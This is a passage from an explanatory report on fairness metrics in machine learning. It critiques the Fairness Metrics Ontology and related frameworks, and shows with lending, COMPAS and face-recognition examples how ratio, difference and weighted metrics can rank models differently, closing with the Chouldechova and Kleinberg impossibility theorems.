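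The reasoner can also draw conclusions from subclass relations. Equalized odds consists of equal opportunity and predictive equality, so a programmer can define it as the class of models that satisfy both. Suppose the bank lowers group A's false positive rate to 0.20 without changing the true positive rates. The reasoner can then infer that the model satisfies equalized odds. Conversely, if someone records only that a model satisfies equalized odds, the reasoner infers that it satisfies equal opportunity. FAID's *Fairness Reporting*, the guide to an FMO-based format for recording fairness tests, states the general principle that a model that satisfies one notion also satisfies all of that notion's superclasses.

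Failures need more care, because OWL doesn't treat a missing fact as false. If the graph contains no false positive rates, the reasoner can't infer whether the model satisfies equalized odds, so an auditor can't assume that a missing notion is a failed one. To derive a failure, the reasoner needs the recorded difference of 0.10 and a rule that any value other than 0 means the notion does not hold.

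The inference is only sound if the metric is exact, and two of the regression metrics in FMO are not. The file describes "cross-pair group fairness" as a metric of statistical parity. It averages the score differences between all pairs of people from different groups, giving more weight to pairs with similar true outcomes, and squares the average. The model in the earlier example gives everyone in group A a score of 50, and gives half of group B a 0 and the other half a 100. If everyone has the same true outcome, all the weights are equal. Half the differences are 50 and half are −50, so the metric is 0 even though the two groups have no scores in common.

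"AUC parity" has the same weakness. Its entry describes predictions that do not depend on the protected attribute, but its formula gives the share of pairs in which the person from one group has the higher score. That share is 0.5 when the two groups have the same distribution of scores and there are no ties, but it is also 0.5 for this model. A reasoner that inferred statistical parity from a perfect value on either metric would be wrong. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov metric, which is also in the file, would have detected the difference between the groups' score distributions.

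### The synthetic-data evaluation and the Explorer

*An Ontology for Fairness Metrics* evaluated FMO through a case study of how reasoning-based queries had guided a fairness evaluation of a synthetic data model. Such models generate artificial records that resemble real ones, for example so that hospitals can share data without exposing patients. Karan Bhanot, who co-authored the ontology, had already published on fairness in synthetic healthcare data. The case study shows that the queries are usable in practice, but showing that they lead non-experts to better choices would require comparing people who choose metrics with and without the ontology.

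Most users would not write SPARQL queries, so the group built a web application, the Fairness Metrics Explorer. Users select requirements from lists, and the application turns their selections into a query. RPI's *Fairness Metrics Ontology (FMO)* page describes the application as a way to search for both metrics and notions, with a page for each class, but the filters stored in the ontology file all select notions. A user can filter by the type of machine learning problem, the worldview, the high-level notion or the evaluation metric that the notion prioritizes. For example, a bank analyst could ask for notions that apply to classification and depend on the true positive rate.

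In this design, the user makes the substantive choice first, by asking which errors matter and arriving at a fairness notion. The user then needs a metric for that notion, but the filters don't offer comparable help in choosing between a difference and a ratio.

### Entries that mix the two

Several entries combine a number and a condition, or have a name that suggests one while their definition gives the other.

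| Entry | Number involved | Condition involved |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Ratio of positive rates | Ratio is at least 0.80 |
| Mean difference | Difference in average predictions | Average predictions are equal |
| Pairwise statistical parity difference | Difference between two pairwise probabilities | Difference is at most a limit, ε |
| Pairwise equal opportunity difference | Pairwise probability for each pair of groups | Each probability is at least a limit, κ |
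| Accuracy parity | Difference in average error | Difference is at most a set formula |

FMO's entry for disparate impact first defines a metric, the selection rate of the protected group divided by that of the other group. It then adds that the "industry standard" for fairness is a ratio of at least 0.80, a version of the four-fifths rule from American employment practice. A bank could therefore report its disparate impact as 0.83, which is the metric, or as "passed", which is the fairness notion with its threshold applied. The name adds to the confusion, because disparate impact is a form of discrimination in American law, whereas a disparate impact of 1 in FMO means that both groups are selected at the same rate.

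Mean difference has the opposite problem, in that its content is right but its name is misleading. The name sounds like a number, but the file defines mean difference as the condition that average predictions are equal. The corresponding metric has a separate entry, "group mean difference".

The pairwise entries concern ranking. Suppose a lender compares one applicant from each group, and one of them is in fact the better risk. Pairwise equal opportunity requires the model to rank the better applicant higher equally often, whichever group that applicant comes from. If the model does so 90% of the time when the better applicant is from group A and 70% when the better applicant is from group B, it fails the notion by 20 percentage points. The entry for "pairwise equal opportunity difference" requires each probability to be at least κ, although its name suggests it would measure the gap between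 them. It describes this requirement as both a "metric" and a "thresholded version" of the notion.

The condition is neither pairwise equal opportunity nor a thresholded version of it. If κ is 0.65, the model passes despite the gap. If κ is 0.75, the model fails, but so does a model that ranks correctly 70% of the time in both cases and therefore satisfies pairwise equal opportunity. A thresholded version of a notion can't exclude a model that satisfies the notion. The condition is closer to bounded group loss, which limits each group's error separately. The formula also requires only that the inequality hold "for some" κ between 0 and 1, which is true of every model because κ could be 0. The condition can exclude a model only if κ is fixed in advance.

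"Pairwise statistical parity difference", by contrast, is a thresholded notion because it limits the difference between two probabilities. Its entry nevertheless describes it as a "thresholded metric", although the file has a class for thresholded notions but not for thresholded metrics.

For accuracy parity, the file correctly separates the metric from the condition by listing the difference in average error on its own, as "error gap". The problem is the condition's limit on that difference, a formula whose first term is 8M² times the distance between the groups' distributions of true outcomes, where M is the largest size an outcome or prediction can have. If the error is squared error, it can't exceed 4M², its value when the outcome is M and the prediction is −M. The first term alone reaches 4M² when the distance is 0.5 on its scale of 0 to 1. At that distance or above, every model satisfies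 accuracy parity, however unequal its errors, provided the other term, which depends on the gap in average predictions, isn't negative. The limit grows automatically as the groups' outcomes diverge, whereas a bank that sets a limit of 0.05 is judging how much inequality to tolerate.

Some of the file's other errors are plainly slips. The definition of an "algorithm-specific" notion repeats that of an "algorithm-agnostic" one, and "max-over-clusters" is defined as taking the minimum. In the entry for bounded group loss, a model that satisfies it is wrongly said to perform equally well for both groups. This is false because average errors of 2 and 9 both satisfy a limit of 10. The same entry contains a working note that the researchers forgot to delete, in which they consider bringing in "thresholded metrics" from their earlier paper and, a sentence later, call the same idea a "threshold notion".

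Unlike the copying errors, the mixed entries follow a pattern. Most involve a threshold, where a number and a condition occur together and the literature often gives both the same name. The two can still be clearly separated. "Disparate impact" splits fully into a ratio and the requirement that the ratio be at least 0.80, and the other thresholded entries split in the same way. But the distinction is hard to maintain when taking names from papers that ignore it. For example, the tutorial *Understanding Fairness Notions in Data-Driven Decision Making*, which reproduces FMO's diagram, defines a notion as a principle and a metric as a way to measure it, but soon afterwards calls equal opportunity a "group fairness metric".

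### Later designs

Later researchers have put the threshold in different places. In the reporting format that FAID describes, each metric has one field for its value and another for its threshold, so a reader can apply a different threshold to the same value. A third field records whether a bigger value is better. This works for accuracy but not for a ratio of selection rates, which is best at exactly 1, where the groups' selection rates are equal.

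Doc-BiasO (Russo and Vidal, 2025), an ontology of bias in datasets and models, includes the threshold in the measure. Its central class, "bias measure", has four dimensions: the target group, the attributes that may contribute to bias, the method of comparing groups, and the thresholds or criteria that indicate bias. In FMO's terms, a bias measure therefore combines a metric with a thresholded notion.

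Russo and Vidal's example shows how this can lose information. They applied two measures of representation to 2018 census data on age from California and Florida. "Data coverage" requires a minimum number of records for each age group, in this case 100, and every group in both states passed. "Representation rate" requires the ratio between the sizes of any two groups to reach a threshold, for which they give 0.67 as an example. The knowledge graph stores "true" or "false" for each comparison. California had 101,029 people aged 45 to 64, 54,396 aged 65 to 84 and 4,603 aged 85 to 90. The two older groups are 0.54 and 0.05 times the size of the largest, but at a threshold of 0.67 both results are "false".

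The stored answers also don't always show which group is the small one. Russo and Vidal report that the California data are always biased against people aged 45 to 64, who are by far the largest group. Presumably the comparisons failed because the other groups were much smaller. Their second example, on detecting fake news, has separate fields for the score and the threshold, so Doc-BiasO can keep the score if users record it.

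Russo and Vidal say that they reuse FMO, but they did not import all of it because some of its concepts would have duplicated those in their own ontology. They write in one passage that FMO's fairness notion "measures" bias, and in another that a fairness notion is itself measured with a fairness metric. Only the second description fits FMO's definitions. Their attempt to align FMO automatically with a vocabulary of AI risks shows that similar names are weak evidence of similar meanings. The software matched FMO's separation-family notions with "Sound Source Separation", and the researchers had to mark the match as incorrect.

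The University of Bologna's *fairness_ontology* (ai-unibo) separates notions from metrics, and also covers biases, evaluation methods and the scientific sources of its definitions. In *AI-fairness*, a separate project from the same university, Ciatto, Matteini and colleagues propose a questionnaire to guide organisations that build AI systems. They separate notions from metrics because, they argue, notions vary with context and the people affected, while metrics are statistical formulas for measuring those notions. They cite FMO as an effort to organise the formulas, and treat the boundary between fair and unfair as a legal and social question. *How Fair Are We?* (d'Aloisio, 2024) presents MODNESS, a modelling tool in which users first define a concept of fairness, then assemble metrics to evaluate it. The tool generates the code.

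*Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (Mendez and Kampik, 2025) instead uses one category, the "fairness measure", for both notions and metrics. A fairness measure is a function that takes an outcome, meaning a record of who received what, and returns a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means fair. A yes-or-no notion is a fairness measure that returns only 0 or 1. Unlike FMO, this framework applies fairness to a distribution of goods, whether or not a predictive model produced it.

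The framework is simple and flexible. One of their measures, equality, returns 1 if everyone receives the same amount and 0 otherwise. Another is Jain's index, which engineers use to judge how evenly a computer network shares its capacity among n users:

J = (x₁ + … + xₙ)² / (n × (x₁² + … + xₙ²))

where x₁ to xₙ are the amounts that the users receive. If four users each receive 20 megabits per second, J is 1. If three receive 20 and the fourth receives nothing, J is 0.75, and if only one user receives anything, J is 0.25. Since J is 1 only when all the shares are equal, it is an exact metric of equality. But the framework has no relation like FMO's "measurement of some fairness notion", so equality and Jain's index are simply two fairness measures, and nothing in the framework links one to the other.

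Thresholds can also be hidden in such functions. Mendez and Kampik's example of group fairness for loans returns 1 if the two groups' approval rates differ by less than 1% of the larger rate, so rates of 60% and 59.5% count as fair. In FMO, this would be a thresholded notion, but here the tolerance appears only in the formula.

Their example for equalized odds shows the risk of using a number without stating the fairness notion to check it against. Prompted by the COMPAS case, they define a measure as the absolute correlation between belonging to the protected group and being wrongly rated high risk. A correlation of 0 means no association, which should be the fair result, but in their framework 0 means unfair. They reversed the Gini index for this reason but did not reverse the correlation.

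The measure doesn't match equalized odds either. Their example has six people, three in each group. One person in the first group and two in the second do not reoffend. A system that rated all six as high risk would have true and false positive rates of 1 in both groups, so it would satisfy equalized odds. A correct measure on this scale would return 1, but the correlation would be about 0.33 because the second group has more people who could be wrongly rated high risk.

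## Can two metrics of the same notion rank models differently?

They can, even with only two groups. Suppose a bank is comparing two lending models. The strict one approves 2% of group A and 1% of group B, while the lenient one approves 60% and 50%. Both fail statistical parity, and the bank wants to know which comes closer to satisfying it.

| Metric | Strict model | Lenient model | Closer to parity |
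|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in approval rates | 0.01 | 0.10 | Strict |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.50 | 0.83 | Lenient |
| Difference in refusal rates | 0.01 | 0.10 | Strict |
| Ratio of refusal rates | 0.99 | 0.80 | Strict |

If a model approves two groups equally often, it also refuses them equally often, so all four rows belong to the same notion. The same models satisfy all four metrics, but the metrics can rank the models that fail differently. The size of the difference is the same for approvals and refusals, but the ratio isn't, so "the ratio" is a single metric only when the outcome it counts is specified.

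The reason for the disagreement is that a ratio takes the level of the rates into account:

ratio = 1 − (difference ÷ larger rate)

The strict model's difference of 0.01 is half of its larger approval rate, while the lenient model's difference of 0.10 is only a sixth of its larger rate. The strict model's larger refusal rate is 0.99, so the same difference of 0.01 is only about 1% of it.

If both of one model's rates lie within the range between the other's, the difference and both ratios all rank that model as closer to parity. For example, a model with rates of 58% and 60% ranks as closer than one with rates of 50% and 60% on all three metrics. The order can change only when neither model's range contains the other's.

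### Reversals in face recognition

Such reversals also occur with real systems. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, compared metrics using published results for five face recognition algorithms. The notion here is equality of opportunity between women and men. These are the results for white faces, with true positive rates in per cent:

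| Algorithm | Women | Men | Difference (points) | Ratio of error rates | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.67 | 86.22 | 9.56 | 1.69 | 279 |
| 2 | 89.44 | 96.56 | 7.11 | 3.07 | 205 |
| 3 | 90.11 | 97.11 | 7.00 | 3.42 | 193 |
| 4 | 92.67 | 95.78 | 3.11 | 1.74 | 946 |
| 5 | 95.78 | 98.78 | 3.00 | 3.46 | 462 |

Algorithm 5 is the best of the five by difference and the worst by the ratio of error rates, and algorithm 1 is the reverse. Algorithm 5 fails on 4.22% of women and 1.22% of men, a difference of only 3 percentage points, but women are more than three times as likely as men to suffer an error. The ratio of true positive rates gives the same order as the difference, with algorithm 5 first and algorithm 1 last.

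The last column shows the metric that Ivrissimtzis and colleagues propose, which is the number of people one would have to test to detect the gap statistically. A larger number means less bias. The metric treats the measured rates as exact, so it measures the gap's size and doesn't test whether the gap is real. Algorithm 4 is the best by this metric, so three metrics of one notion rank three different algorithms first. The required sample size gives the same order whether one counts successes or errors. Of the two lending models, it ranks the strict one as closer to parity, since detecting its gap would take almost six times as many people.

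### The case for ratios

In *No-Free-Fairness*, which proves limits on how fair a learning system can be, Than (2026) argues for measuring unfairness as the ratio between two groups' average losses, such as their error rates. Than compares error rates of 51% and 50% with error rates of 2% and 1%. The difference is 1 percentage point in both cases, but the ratio is 1.02 in the first and 2 in the second. When errors are rare, a gap of 1 point can mean that one group faces twice the risk.

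Than also argues that a shrinking difference can hide a growing disproportion. If an update cuts one group's error rate from 20% to 8% and another's from 10% to 2%, the difference falls from 10 points to 6, but the ratio rises from 2 to 4. Than counts this as a widening inequity, while someone who cares about how many extra errors the worse-off group suffers would call it progress.

Limiting the difference between two groups' error rates doesn't limit their ratio. If a bank allows a gap of 1 percentage point, error rates of 1.1% and 0.1% pass, although one is eleven times the other. A limit on the ratio does limit the difference. For example, if the lower rate is at least 80% of the higher one, they can't differ by more than 20 percentage points.

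Than adds that regulators already use ratios, as in the American four-fifths rule, and that epidemiologists use relative risk. But the four-fifths rule compares selection rates, while Than's ratio usually compares costs. The strict lending model fails the rule because its ratio of selection rates is 0.50, yet its ratio of costs is 0.99 if the cost to an applicant is being refused. The legal precedent therefore supports comparing selection rates by ratio, but not using ratios in general.

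Than sets a floor, c, for the denominator because a ratio means little when both rates are tiny. If the comparison group's error rate is below c, the formula uses c instead. This prevents trivial gaps from producing huge ratios, but the metric is no longer exact. With a floor of 5%, an error rate of 5% against 1% in the comparison group gives 5 ÷ 5 = 1, the perfect value, although the rates are unequal. Equal rates of 1% give 0.2.

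### The case for differences

The difference in approval rates measures how many people are affected. If 1,000 people from group B apply, the strict model approves 10 fewer of them than it would at group A's rate, while the lenient model approves 100 fewer. The ratio of approval rates measures the proportional drop in each person's chance of approval. Under the strict model, belonging to group B halves an applicant's already small chance of a loan.

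Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, tested six measures on artificial data with a known amount of discrimination. Each dataset had 10,000 people with random scores. In a chosen share of the data, from none to all, Žliobaitė reassigned people's groups so that the favoured group held the highest scores. When few people received a positive decision, the measures that are ratios rose steeply, and data with almost no discrimination could look highly discriminatory. The ratios are also asymmetric. The protected group's rate of positive decisions divided by the other group's is between 0 and 1 when the protected group has the lower rate, but can be any value above 1 when it has the higher rate. For these reasons, Žliobaitė advised against using ratios.

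The plain difference also has a problem, since it can be small even when the protected group receives every refusal. Suppose 90% of applicants belong to the protected group and the bank approves 90% of all applicants. If every refusal falls on the protected group, its approval rate is 89%, against 100% for the others, a difference of only 11 points. Žliobaitė therefore recommends a normalised difference, which divides the actual difference by the largest one possible at the same overall approval rate. Here it is 11 ÷ 11 = 1, the maximum.

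The normalised difference reverses the ranking of the two lending models. If the groups are the same size, the strict model approves 1.5% of all applicants. Giving all those approvals to group A would produce rates of 3% and 0%, so the largest possible difference is 3 points and the normalised difference is 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33. The lenient model approves 55% of all applicants, so the most unequal rates possible are 100% and 10%, and its normalised difference is 10 ÷ 90 = 0.11. The lenient model is closer to parity by this metric, as it was by the ratio of approvals, even though the metric came from an argument against ratios.

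Part of the experiment's result also follows from a definition. Žliobaitė defines discrimination as complete when the favoured group holds all the top scores, however few approvals there are, and the normalised difference is designed to equal 1 in that case. Someone who thinks 10 lost loans matter less than 100 would not accept this definition.

In *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) prefer differences for a more practical reason. They study language-processing systems, such as programs that classify a sentence as positive or negative and may do worse when it mentions certain groups. They argue that a ratio misleads readers who can't see the original rates, because it exaggerates gaps between low rates and understates gaps between high ones. Readers who know the scale can interpret a difference without seeing those rates. Like the other side of this dispute,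 they appeal to medicine, citing similar warnings about the reporting of health risks.

### Which disadvantaged people an investigator sees

In *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2012) ranked situations, rather than models, within one dataset. They searched 1,000 German credit records for situations in which a protected group, such as foreign workers or older people, was refused credit more often than other applicants. One such situation might be applying for a loan to buy a new car. An investigator has time to check only the top of the list, so the ranking determines whose treatment they examine.

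The same contexts showed disparity under every metric, because the ratio of refusal rates is above 1 exactly when the difference is above 0. But the top 1,000 contexts varied by metric. The top 1,000 by ratio had ratios from 2.1 to 9.5, yet the top 1,000 by difference left out a context with a ratio of 6.3. The cut-off for the difference was about 20 points, so lenders in that context can have refused at most 24% of the protected group and under 4% of the others. The top 1,000 by ratio left out a context with a difference of 36 points and included one with a difference of only 10.

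The lists for the ratio of refusals and the ratio of approvals overlapped the least. According to Pedreschi and colleagues, the EU Court of Justice has emphasised the ratio of refusals, American courts mainly use the ratio of approvals, and British law mentions the difference. Investigators in different countries could therefore apply the same notion to the same records and examine largely different cases. The lists also changed when Pedreschi and colleagues compared the protected group with all applicants instead of with the unprotected ones.

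### More than two groups

With three or more groups, a metric has to combine several gaps. Suppose one model approves 50%, 50% and 30% of three equally large groups, and another approves 61%, 50% and 39%.

| Metric | 50, 50, 30 | 61, 50, 39 | Closer to parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rate minus lowest | 20 | 22 | 50, 50, 30 |
| Lowest rate divided by highest | 0.60 | 0.64 | 61, 50, 39 |
| Variance | 88.9 | 80.7 | 61, 50, 39 |

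The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Squaring gives extra weight to a group that is far from the rest, such as the one at 30%, whereas the range does not depend on the middle group. Choosing between the two metrics means deciding whether it is worse for one group to be far from the rest or for the groups to be spread evenly over a slightly wider range.

Equalized odds raises the same problem with only two groups, because it has two gaps. One of the earlier models has a single gap of 10 points, in false positive rates, and the other has two gaps of 6 points. The model with two gaps is closer to equalized odds when measured by the larger gap (6 against 10), but the model with one gap is closer when measured by the average (5 against 6). With a weighted average, the model with one gap is closer as long as false positives carry less than 60% of the weight. A court that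 is especially worried about wrongly labelling people dangerous might therefore rank the models differently from a court that is equally worried about both errors.

Czarnowska and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in language processing and found 26 metrics, 22 of which are special cases of three general formulas. One formula compares pairs of groups, another compares each group with a background such as the whole dataset, and the third compares all groups at once. To get a particular metric, a researcher chooses the quantity to compute for each group, a function for comparing the results, and a number to divide by. Changing the quantity can change the notion itself, for example from statistical parity to equality of opportunity, while changing the comparison function or the divisor changes only the metric.

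They then applied the metrics to three language models and traced the disagreements to these choices. Two influential metrics add up each group's gap from the overall error rate without dividing by the number of groups. If every group's gap is 0.02, the total is 0.06 for the three age groups in their experiment and 0.26 for the thirteen disability groups, although no group is treated worse. Another metric adds up the gaps between all pairs of groups but divides by the number of groups rather than the number of pairs. Thirteen groups form 78 pairs, so the result is six times the average gap between pairs.

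Even when the division is correct, an average can hide a large gap that affects only a few groups. Czarnowska and colleagues observed this when they tested how well a system recognised country names, sorted into six groups by national income. They recommend publishing the result for each group as well as the total. Žliobaitė, after conversations with legal experts, recommends reporting the largest gap and mentions a sum weighted by group size as an alternative.

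### Inequality indices

Speicher and colleagues, who measure unfairness as inequality in people's benefit scores, tried to base these choices on general principles. For statistical parity, for example, an approval is worth 1 and a refusal 0. They took the principles from economics, where researchers had already worked out conditions that a good index should meet:

- Anonymity: only the benefits matter, not who receives them.
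- Population invariance: duplicating the whole population leaves the index unchanged.
- Transfer principle: moving some benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one lowers the index, provided they don't swap places.
- Zero-normalisation: the index is 0 when everyone receives the same benefit.

These axioms rule out some familiar metrics. The range fails the transfer principle. If four people have benefits of 0, 1, 3 and 4, moving half a unit from the person with 3 to the person with 1 reduces inequality, but the range is still 4. Speicher and colleagues choose an index from a family called generalized entropy, which meets all four conditions:

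E = (1/2n) × Σ [(bᵢ/μ)² − 1]

Here n is the number of people, bᵢ is the benefit of person i, μ is the average benefit, and Σ is the sum over everyone. The index is scale-invariant, so doubling everyone's benefit doesn't change it. It can also be split into a between-group part, calculated as if everyone received their group's average, and a within-group part for the inequality inside the groups.

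Scale invariance commits the user to relative comparisons, with the same consequences as choosing a ratio. Speicher and colleagues give an example in which group A makes up 70% of the people who should receive a negative prediction and group B makes up 30%. One classifier has false positive rates of 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, and the other has 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B. The difference in rates is 0.2 for both classifiers, but the between-group index is 0.06 for the first, where the larger group has the higher rate, and 0.04 for the second, where the smaller group does. They present this as an advantage of the index.

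In this example, group size affects the index only through the average benefit, because the index divides by the square of that average. The average is 0.26 when the larger group has the higher rate and 0.34 when the smaller group does. These figures treat avoiding a false positive as the benefit, which is reasonable if a positive prediction labels someone dangerous. But if a positive prediction grants a loan, an applicant may see a false positive as the benefit. The index would then be about 0.008 when the larger group has the higher rate and 0.010 when the smaller group does, which reverses the order. The axioms don't determine which outcome counts as a benefit.

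Using only the between-group part of the index can also change the ranking. In their example of two classifiers that each judge ten people, the first has a total index of 0.2 and the second 0.3. Calculating the between-group part from the same data gives 0.025 for the first and 0 for the second. The second classifier is more unfair overall, but it gives all three groups the same average benefit. Strictly, the two numbers measure different notions, since equal averages across groups are a weaker requirement than equal benefits for everyone.

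Speicher and colleagues found that the between-group part was usually tiny. They trained several standard classifiers on COMPAS data for 5,786 defendants and varied the share who received a positive prediction. With logistic regression, the highest total was close to 0.6 and the highest between-group part was 0.01. The between-group share grows as the groups become finer, for example when they combine race, sex and age, and reaches 100% when each person is a separate group.

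Most methods for making models fairer target only the between-group part. Speicher and colleagues tested one that reduces the gap in false negative rates between white and non-white defendants. As they tightened the constraint, inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily, and over part of the range total inequality was higher than with no constraint at all. In that range, an auditor would have reported an improvement using the between-group part but a worsening using the total. Speicher and colleagues acknowledge that people may focus on gaps between groups for legal reasons or to redress particular prejudices. In that case, the anonymity axiom is itself open to question, because it excludes any special concern for who is disadvantaged.

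### Weighting by group size

The number of groups rises quickly when auditors combine characteristics. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate that a modest list of attributes, including nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, yields 2,592 intersectional groups, each defined by a combination such as ethnicity, nationality and gender. Many of them will be very small. They discuss a condition from Michael Kearns and colleagues that multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population:

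share of group × |rate for group − overall rate| < ε

Here ε is the limit. One reason to weight by group size is statistical, since estimates for small groups are unreliable, as Ferrara (2026) also stresses in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. Another is moral, since a gap that affects a million people does more total harm than the same gap affecting a hundred.

The weights can also hide a large gap for a small group. Suppose one model's true positive rate for a group that makes up 0.5% of the population is 70 points below the overall rate, which gives a weighted gap of 0.35 points. Another model's rate for a group that makes up 40% of the population is only 2 points below the overall rate, but its weighted gap is 0.8 points. The first model is closer to equal treatment by the largest weighted gap, but far worse by the largest unweighted gap.

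Himmelreich and colleagues point out that some groups lose all protection. No gap can exceed 1, so if ε is 0.01, a group with less than 1% of the population can never violate the condition. At most 100 groups can each have 1% or more, so at least 2,492 of the 2,592 groups would have no protection. They object that this violates what they call minimal justice, which requires that the standard of fairness not be lower for some groups, such as those that have historically faced discrimination. Disadvantaged groups also tend to be underrepresented in data, so a group can be small in the auditor's data but large in the population.

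The weights also create a bad incentive not to collect more data on minorities. Suppose a model is right for 15% of a minority and 85% of people overall, a gap of 0.70. If the minority makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.007. If the developer collects more data until the minority makes up 20%, and the accuracy figures stay the same, the weighted gap rises to 0.14 (the paper prints 0.014, apparently by mistake). With a limit of 0.05, the model passes before the extra data is collected and fails afterwards.

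Removing the weights is also a choice, because an unweighted maximum gives a group of fifty people as much influence over the ranking as a group of fifty million. Himmelreich and colleagues would accept this, since minimal justice requires the same standard for every group. But Speicher and colleagues want group size to count, as it does when estimating a model's accuracy.

### What a metric adds to its notion

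Some metrics differ only in their units. Because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, the two always rank models the same way. But metrics can also differ in their scale, their rule for combining gaps, and the weights they give to groups or types of error, and each of these differences can reverse a ranking. Statistical parity requires only that the rates be equal, so it provides no basis for choosing among these options.

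Technical arguments can eliminate some candidate metrics, such as a total that grows with the number of groups. Choosing among the rest requires value judgements about whether halving a slim chance is worse than taking a good chance from more people, whether one large gap is worse than several moderate ones, and how much a small group should count. The axioms for inequality indices make some of these judgements explicit, but accepting the axioms is still a value judgement.

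Himmelreich and colleagues call fairness metrics "meta-metrics" because each one reduces the results for many groups to a single number. If a bank publishes the approval rate and size of every group, readers who disagree about scales or weights can each calculate the metric they prefer. If it publishes only a ratio of 0.83, they can't work out the difference between the approval rates, because rates of 60% and 50% give that ratio, and so do rates of 6% and 5%.

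## Can metrics that belong to different notions be compared?

An audit of the lending model from the start of this report might list these results:

| Metric | Notion it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in selection rates | Statistical parity | 0.10 |
| Ratio of selection rates | Statistical parity | 0.83 |
| Difference in true positive rates | Equality of opportunity | 0 |
| Difference in positive predictive values | Predictive parity | 0 |

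The difference and the ratio of selection rates both measure how far those rates are from equal. The other rows concern different requirements, so a model can score perfectly on one metric and not on another. Better measurement can't settle a disagreement between two auditors about which of these notions to use, because they disagree about what should be equal.

### Why five points are not always five points

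Suppose one model has a gap of 5 percentage points in selection rates and another has a gap of 5 points in true positive rates. In a group of 1,000 applicants, 500 of whom would repay, the selection gap amounts to 50 approvals. The gap in true positive rates amounts to 25, because that rate covers only the applicants who would repay. If only 20 of the 1,000 would repay, the gap in true positive rates amounts to one approval.

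The two gaps are on different scales even when they are counted in people instead of percentage points, because every refusal counts equally under statistical parity, whereas only refusals of people who would repay count under equality of opportunity. Closing one gap can also open another. The bank could equalise its selection rates by approving 10 more people in group B. If all 10 would repay, group B's true positive rate rises from 0.80 to 1.00, which creates a gap of 0.20 in true positive rates. If all 10 would default, the true positive rates stay equal, but group B's positive predictive value falls from 0.80 to 0.67.

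A shared formula doesn't make metrics comparable either. Than writes false negative rates, false positive rates and average costs as a group's average loss, so that one theorem can cover all three. But a false negative rate averages over people whose true outcome is positive, while a false positive rate averages over people whose true outcome is negative.

Applying the same limit to metrics from different notions does not make them comparable. *Fair Enough* (Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) followed the convention of IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit, which treats a metric whose perfect value is 0 as "fair" if it lies between −0.1 and 0.1. On the COMPAS data, the paper's standard model failed on its selection gap, which was 26 percentage points. It passed on its between-group inequality index, which was 0.002, but that index is almost always tiny. The toolkit also offers a "coefficient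 of variation", which is twice the square root of the index. A limit of 0.1 on the coefficient therefore equals a limit of 0.0025 on the index, which is 40 times stricter than 0.1. On data about Titanic passengers, the between-group index passed and the coefficient calculated from it failed.

An auditor could average the lending model's gaps in selection rates and true positive rates, which gives 0.05. The average of the absolute gaps is an exact metric of a stricter notion that requires both equalities. But equal weights imply that a point of one gap is as bad as a point of the other, which neither notion supports.

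Metrics that belong to different notions might be comparable through the consequences of decisions. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) considers a sentencing policy that gives high-risk defendants a longer penalty than everyone else. The expected difference in penalty between two groups is the gap in their high-risk rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If the penalties are three years and one year, a gap of 10 points in false positive rates means that the worse-off group's non-reoffenders get 0.2 years more on average than the other group's. The same gap in true positive rates means the same difference for reoffenders. Both gaps are now in years, but adding them relies on an assumption many people would reject, that an extra year is as unfair to someone who would reoffend as to someone who wouldn't.

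### The impossibility theorems

Chouldechova also proved that predictive parity and equalized odds conflict when base rates differ. The proof needs only the definitions of the rates. In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people have a positive outcome. If FNR is the false negative rate, the model correctly identifies

true positives = pN × (1 − FNR)

If PPV is the positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect positive predictions for every correct one:

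false positives = pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by the (1 − p)N people with a negative outcome gives the false positive rate, FPR:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, p/(1 − p) differs between them, so their false positive rates generally differ too. Here are two groups of 1,000 people with a PPV of 0.7, an FNR of 0.3 and base rates of 50% and 40%:

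| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a positive outcome | 500 | 400 |
| True positives (70% of them) | 350 | 280 |
| All positive predictions (70% correct) | 500 | 400 |
| False positives | 150 | 120 |
| People with a negative outcome | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 20% |

The lending model's false positive rates of 0.30 and 0.20 follow in the same way from its equal PPVs of 0.80, equal FNRs of 0.20, and base rates of 60% and 50%. The bank couldn't have removed that gap without making the PPVs or the FNRs unequal.

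In the COMPAS data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Given those rates, the theorem requires that, with equal PPVs and equal FNRs, the false positive rate for Black defendants be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The rates ProPublica reported, 45% and 23%, are further apart than the theorem requires, mainly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

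The conflict disappears if base rates are equal or if PPV is 1 in both groups. A PPV of 1 means the model makes no false positives, so its false positive rate is 0 whatever the base rate, even if it misses 30% of the positive cases.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. They consider three conditions:

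- Calibration within groups, in the stronger sense: in each group, scores match the actual shares of positive outcomes.
- Balance for the positive class: people with a positive outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people with a negative outcome have the same average score in both groups.

Call the average score y for people with a positive outcome and x for people with a negative one. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so

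(1 − p)x + py = p, which gives x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

The balance conditions require both groups to have the same x and y. If their base rates differ, the equation can hold for both groups only when x is 0 and y is 1, which means prediction is perfect. So a score can meet all three conditions only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

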